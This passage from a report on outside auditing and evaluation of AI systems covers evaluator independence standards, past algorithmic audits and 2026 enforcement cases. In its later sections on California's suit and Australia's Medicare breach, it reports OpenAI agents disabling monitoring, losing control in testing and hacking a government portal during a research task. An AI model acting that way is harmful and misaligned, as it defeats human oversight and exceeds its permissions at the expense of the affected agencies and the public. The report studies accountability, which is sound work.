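A limit on data doesn't protect ideas, since an evaluator could describe a new training method in one email. Companies therefore also control where evaluators work and bind them with agreements. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. A confidentiality agreement can make an evaluator liable for disclosing secrets, and a cooling-off period can stop them from moving straight to a competitor. OpenAI's protocols include rules on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest.

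A company can take any of these measures without limiting what an evaluator can see. They help less with publication, because competitors can read a public report too. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting material. A company could show the full evidence to a regulator or a second evaluator under the same duties of secrecy, so that at least one party besides the company and the first evaluator could check the conclusions.

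### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. The accord is voluntary, though its signatories call it "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

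Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before there are common standards to audit against.

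Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise with either a rigorous investigation or a friendly review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of the work. Schellman sells accredited audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, even though they fall short of what Altman had promised.

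### What counts as independent?

Evaluators have tried to fill this gap themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The Forum is a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to its *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in AI companies and whether anyone on the team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

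The forum went further in a September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum asked for evaluators that have full editorial control, do no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asked companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. METR's work at Anthropic meets the condition on payment, but Anthropic's right to remove most of the best evidence is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

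The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has large gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) goes through them in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

The question about employment covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks about the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, one member of the team behind METR's November report was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. His source is METR's own disclosures to readers, which went beyond what the checklist required.

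AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar the assessment. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He compares the rule with one that American heart specialists use when writing medical guidelines, which lets a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites.

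Bak-Coleman objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters for organisations like METR, which refuses payment from developers but depends on donations. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic might never mention the stake to METR's researchers, who might still hesitate to publish something that would reduce its value.

Future access is the hardest problem for any checklist, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it has no shares in the company and no job offer from it. METR's researchers admitted that a similar worry had influenced their report on the Hugging Face attack.

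Bak-Coleman wrote his detailed criticisms in reply to people involved in the forum, who had responded to an earlier post of his by pointing him to AEF-1. His suggestions on recent employment and job offers would be easy to adopt. He goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured", since a conflict of interest shows that someone had a reason to be lenient, not that they were. METR has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Still, strict rules on conflicts matter most for heavily redacted reports like METR's, because the less evidence a company lets readers see, the more they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

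The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This could make evaluators less dependent on donors and on the companies they evaluate. They would still need a company's permission to access its systems, unless a law gave them that right.

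## What happens after a test exposes a fault?

An evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding, but someone else usually has to act on it. The best-documented examples involve systems older and simpler than today's language models.

### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. With black-box access, they ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through each product. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

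*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

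The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that the other companies didn't improve just because the whole industry was getting better. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) then used photographs of 80 celebrities to check whether the improvement extended to other tasks. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited and had released a new version. For gender classification, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited. For age estimation, which the earlier audits hadn't covered, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points.

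Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test. Some of the larger gap for age may exist because age is harder to guess than gender. Still, a customer who had read only about the gender results would have had no reason to expect that gap.

In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped offering theirs to American police. These decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender and age estimation from its face-analysis service.

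### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had outside-the-box access through a large hospital, which let them see the algorithm's inputs and scores, the patients' health records, and the quantity the developer had trained it to predict.

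Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the score that automatically made patients candidates for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The algorithm didn't use race, so a paired test that changed only a patient's race would have found no bias. The bias arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. Even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated their needs.

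Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this by training new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. That figure comes from a trial on existing records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals changed what they did. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, telling it to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that the algorithm didn't discriminate. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive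 federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card's credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and set the limits. New York's Department of Financial Services could demand the bank's records, and it analysed decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

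It reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar terms. Couples who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one of them has only ever been an additional user on the other's card.

The department did fault the way the bank had dealt with customers, who couldn't get a clear explanation of their credit limits. A few weeks after the report, Apple announced a version of the card that lets couples share an account and build credit together. The change addressed part of the complaint, though Apple may have been planning it anyway.

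This is the only one of these cases in which a test largely cleared the system, and it took a regulator with access to everyone's applications. One couple's credit limits couldn't have shown whether the system was at fault. But the result covered only the question the department had asked. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million for mishandling customers' disputes and misleading people about interest-free payments.

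### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The model was fairly readable, used 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender and nationality. The city had full access to it and tested it before use. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city then gave some training cases more weight than others, and the gap nearly disappeared.

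In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. Some of that reversal could have been chance in a pilot of that size. But the model was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigating, so it wasn't worth the risk, and the city dropped it that November.

Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the case in 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on and thought the city shouldn't score applicants at all. Dropping the model didn't resolve that objection, and it left the choice to caseworkers, whose own judgements may be biased.

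The city could act quickly because it had developed, used and tested the model itself, and because elected politicians had to defend the result. A company that had sold the model to 50 cities would have had more to lose by withdrawing it.

### New York City's hiring audits

All of these tests were voluntary, but New York City has made one kind of test compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

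The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although people suing under other laws may be able to use that ratio as evidence.

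When a tool gives scores, the ratio can hide a gap between groups because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women do, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audit won't show it.

Missing data can do the same. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 400 applicants didn't give their sex, and 100 of them advanced. The true ratio is 0.74 if all 400 were women and 0.98 if all 400 were men. Gerchick and colleagues found that most of the audits reported no ratios that broke the rule of thumb, but that the tools could often be breaking it once the missing applicants were counted.

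Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies.

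The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. Two employers could use the same tool in slightly different ways, and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is hiding its results.

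Some employers are probably hiding unfavorable audit results. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports that Wright and colleagues studied were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level.

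The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation. A discrimination suit can cost far more, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client with bad results to risk the fine.

### Who checked the checkers

That risk has been small. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025, and called the system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

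The department took those 32 names from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so outsiders had done much of the city's searching. But the department couldn't use a list of companies that had published audits to find companies that should have published one and hadn't.

The department otherwise relied on complaints, and 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected candidates are also unlikely to know that a tool was involved. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

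The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review audits more carefully. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified. The department had hardly looked for violations, but it said that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

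The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The city's record on its own systems is a reason for caution, because a follow-up this year found that it had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations about its use of AI (City & State, 2026).

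### California's suit against OpenAI

When an agent causes harm, the evidence is usually a reconstruction of one event. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The claims remain unproven.

Bonta relies on two state laws. One prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. The other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Depending on how the court counts violations, each defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 incidents, for example, or $2.5 billion for a million misled customers.

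Much of California's case against OpenAI comes from the company's own findings. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, that the suit singles OpenAI out, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports.

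A company that sees its own reports quoted against it may publish less next time. But the state could also use a subpoena to find out what OpenAI hadn't published, and Bonta's office served one in September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may use different definitions of an incident, which a court can examine. If the definitions are the same, withholding a finding could hurt OpenAI more than publishing it would have.

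The court may not need to settle why the agents attacked, because Bonta's case depends more on what OpenAI knew beforehand and what it told the public. The outside investigation didn't cover the period before 26 June, so the state will need other evidence of what OpenAI knew before then.

A coalition of attorneys general from other states has demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

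### Australia's Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts to reconstruct what happened next. A minister released them after a senator asked for them.

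| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the weakness |
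| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The agency could confirm the weakness by testing the portal itself, but finding out why the agent turned from research to hacking would require examining the model and transcripts, which OpenAI holds.

*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

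The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Findings about an agent have mainly been used there to argue for new rules, whereas in California they are evidence against a defendant. The timeline particularly supports a rule requiring prompt notice, since OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the breach and then wrote to a public inbox.

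### What made a finding count

Three things seem to help a finding lead to change: a named party that has to answer for the system, a public result, and a body with the power to act.

| Case | Who had to answer | Public result | Who could force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | The named companies | Yes | Nobody directly |
| Health care | Optum and its parent | Yes | State regulators |
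| Apple Card | Goldman Sachs | Yes | The regulator that investigated |
| Amsterdam | The city | Yes | The city |
| Hiring tools | Employers that accept the law applies to them | From a few | The city, which rarely did |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | In part | A court, if the state wins |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI | After three months | Unclear until there is a new law |

The face-analysis companies changed their products although nobody could force them to. Their customers could compare them with competitors, and they could fix the fault with better training data. Optum could also fix its algorithm without giving up the product. New York City had a law, fines and a responsible department, but it achieved very little because the department seldom used its powers and employers could decide that the law didn't cover them.

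Kun holds that accountability requires a sanction. By that standard, Microsoft wasn't held to account for its errors on darker-skinned women unless bad publicity counts as a sanction, yet it reduced those errors by more than 90%. Sanctions matter more when a fault is expensive to fix or profitable to keep.

The well-known cases also make audits look more effective than they are, because people write about the audits that changed something. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, conclude from earlier research that audits rarely lead to accountability. One reason they give is that auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and don't learn how the organisation around it works. They propose that reviewers also interview everyone from managers to the people affected, and have tried the method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing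 help. Such a review might have caught Optum's choice of target early. But a company with something to hide is unlikely to agree to a review when it is voluntary.

### Can an audit make a weak system look sound?

A published audit may do harm if people treat it as a certificate. Raji and colleagues object to American bills that would have made accreditation of face recognition depend on results like those of *Gender Shades*. Microsoft's software classified gender correctly 99.94% of the time in their test and would presumably have passed, despite the 29-point gap on age. They also point out that a tool can do harm even when it works. Software that sorts everyone into men and women has no correct answer for some people, and more accurate face analysis can help the police watch a community they already watch too closely.

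An employer can comply with New York's law without proving that its hiring software is unbiased. Early news coverage quoted by Gerchick and colleagues nevertheless described the law as making companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Critics call it "audit washing" when a company uses a weak audit to make a system look acceptable.

The reply to critics is that audits supply evidence nobody else has, including the evidence the critics rely on. Raji and colleagues found the gap on age by running another audit, and the comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems only because 32 companies had published something to check. If New York repealed its law, job seekers would know even less about these tools.

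An audit is good evidence about the task, groups and period it covered, but a poor basis for approving the whole system. Diakopoulos therefore wants auditors to state which questions they did and didn't ask and how good their data was, which also leaves a company less room to dispute the result. For hiring tools, Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format and a central public collection that keeps old audits. Several employers had replaced each year's posted audit with the next one, so nobody could see whether their tools were getting fairer.
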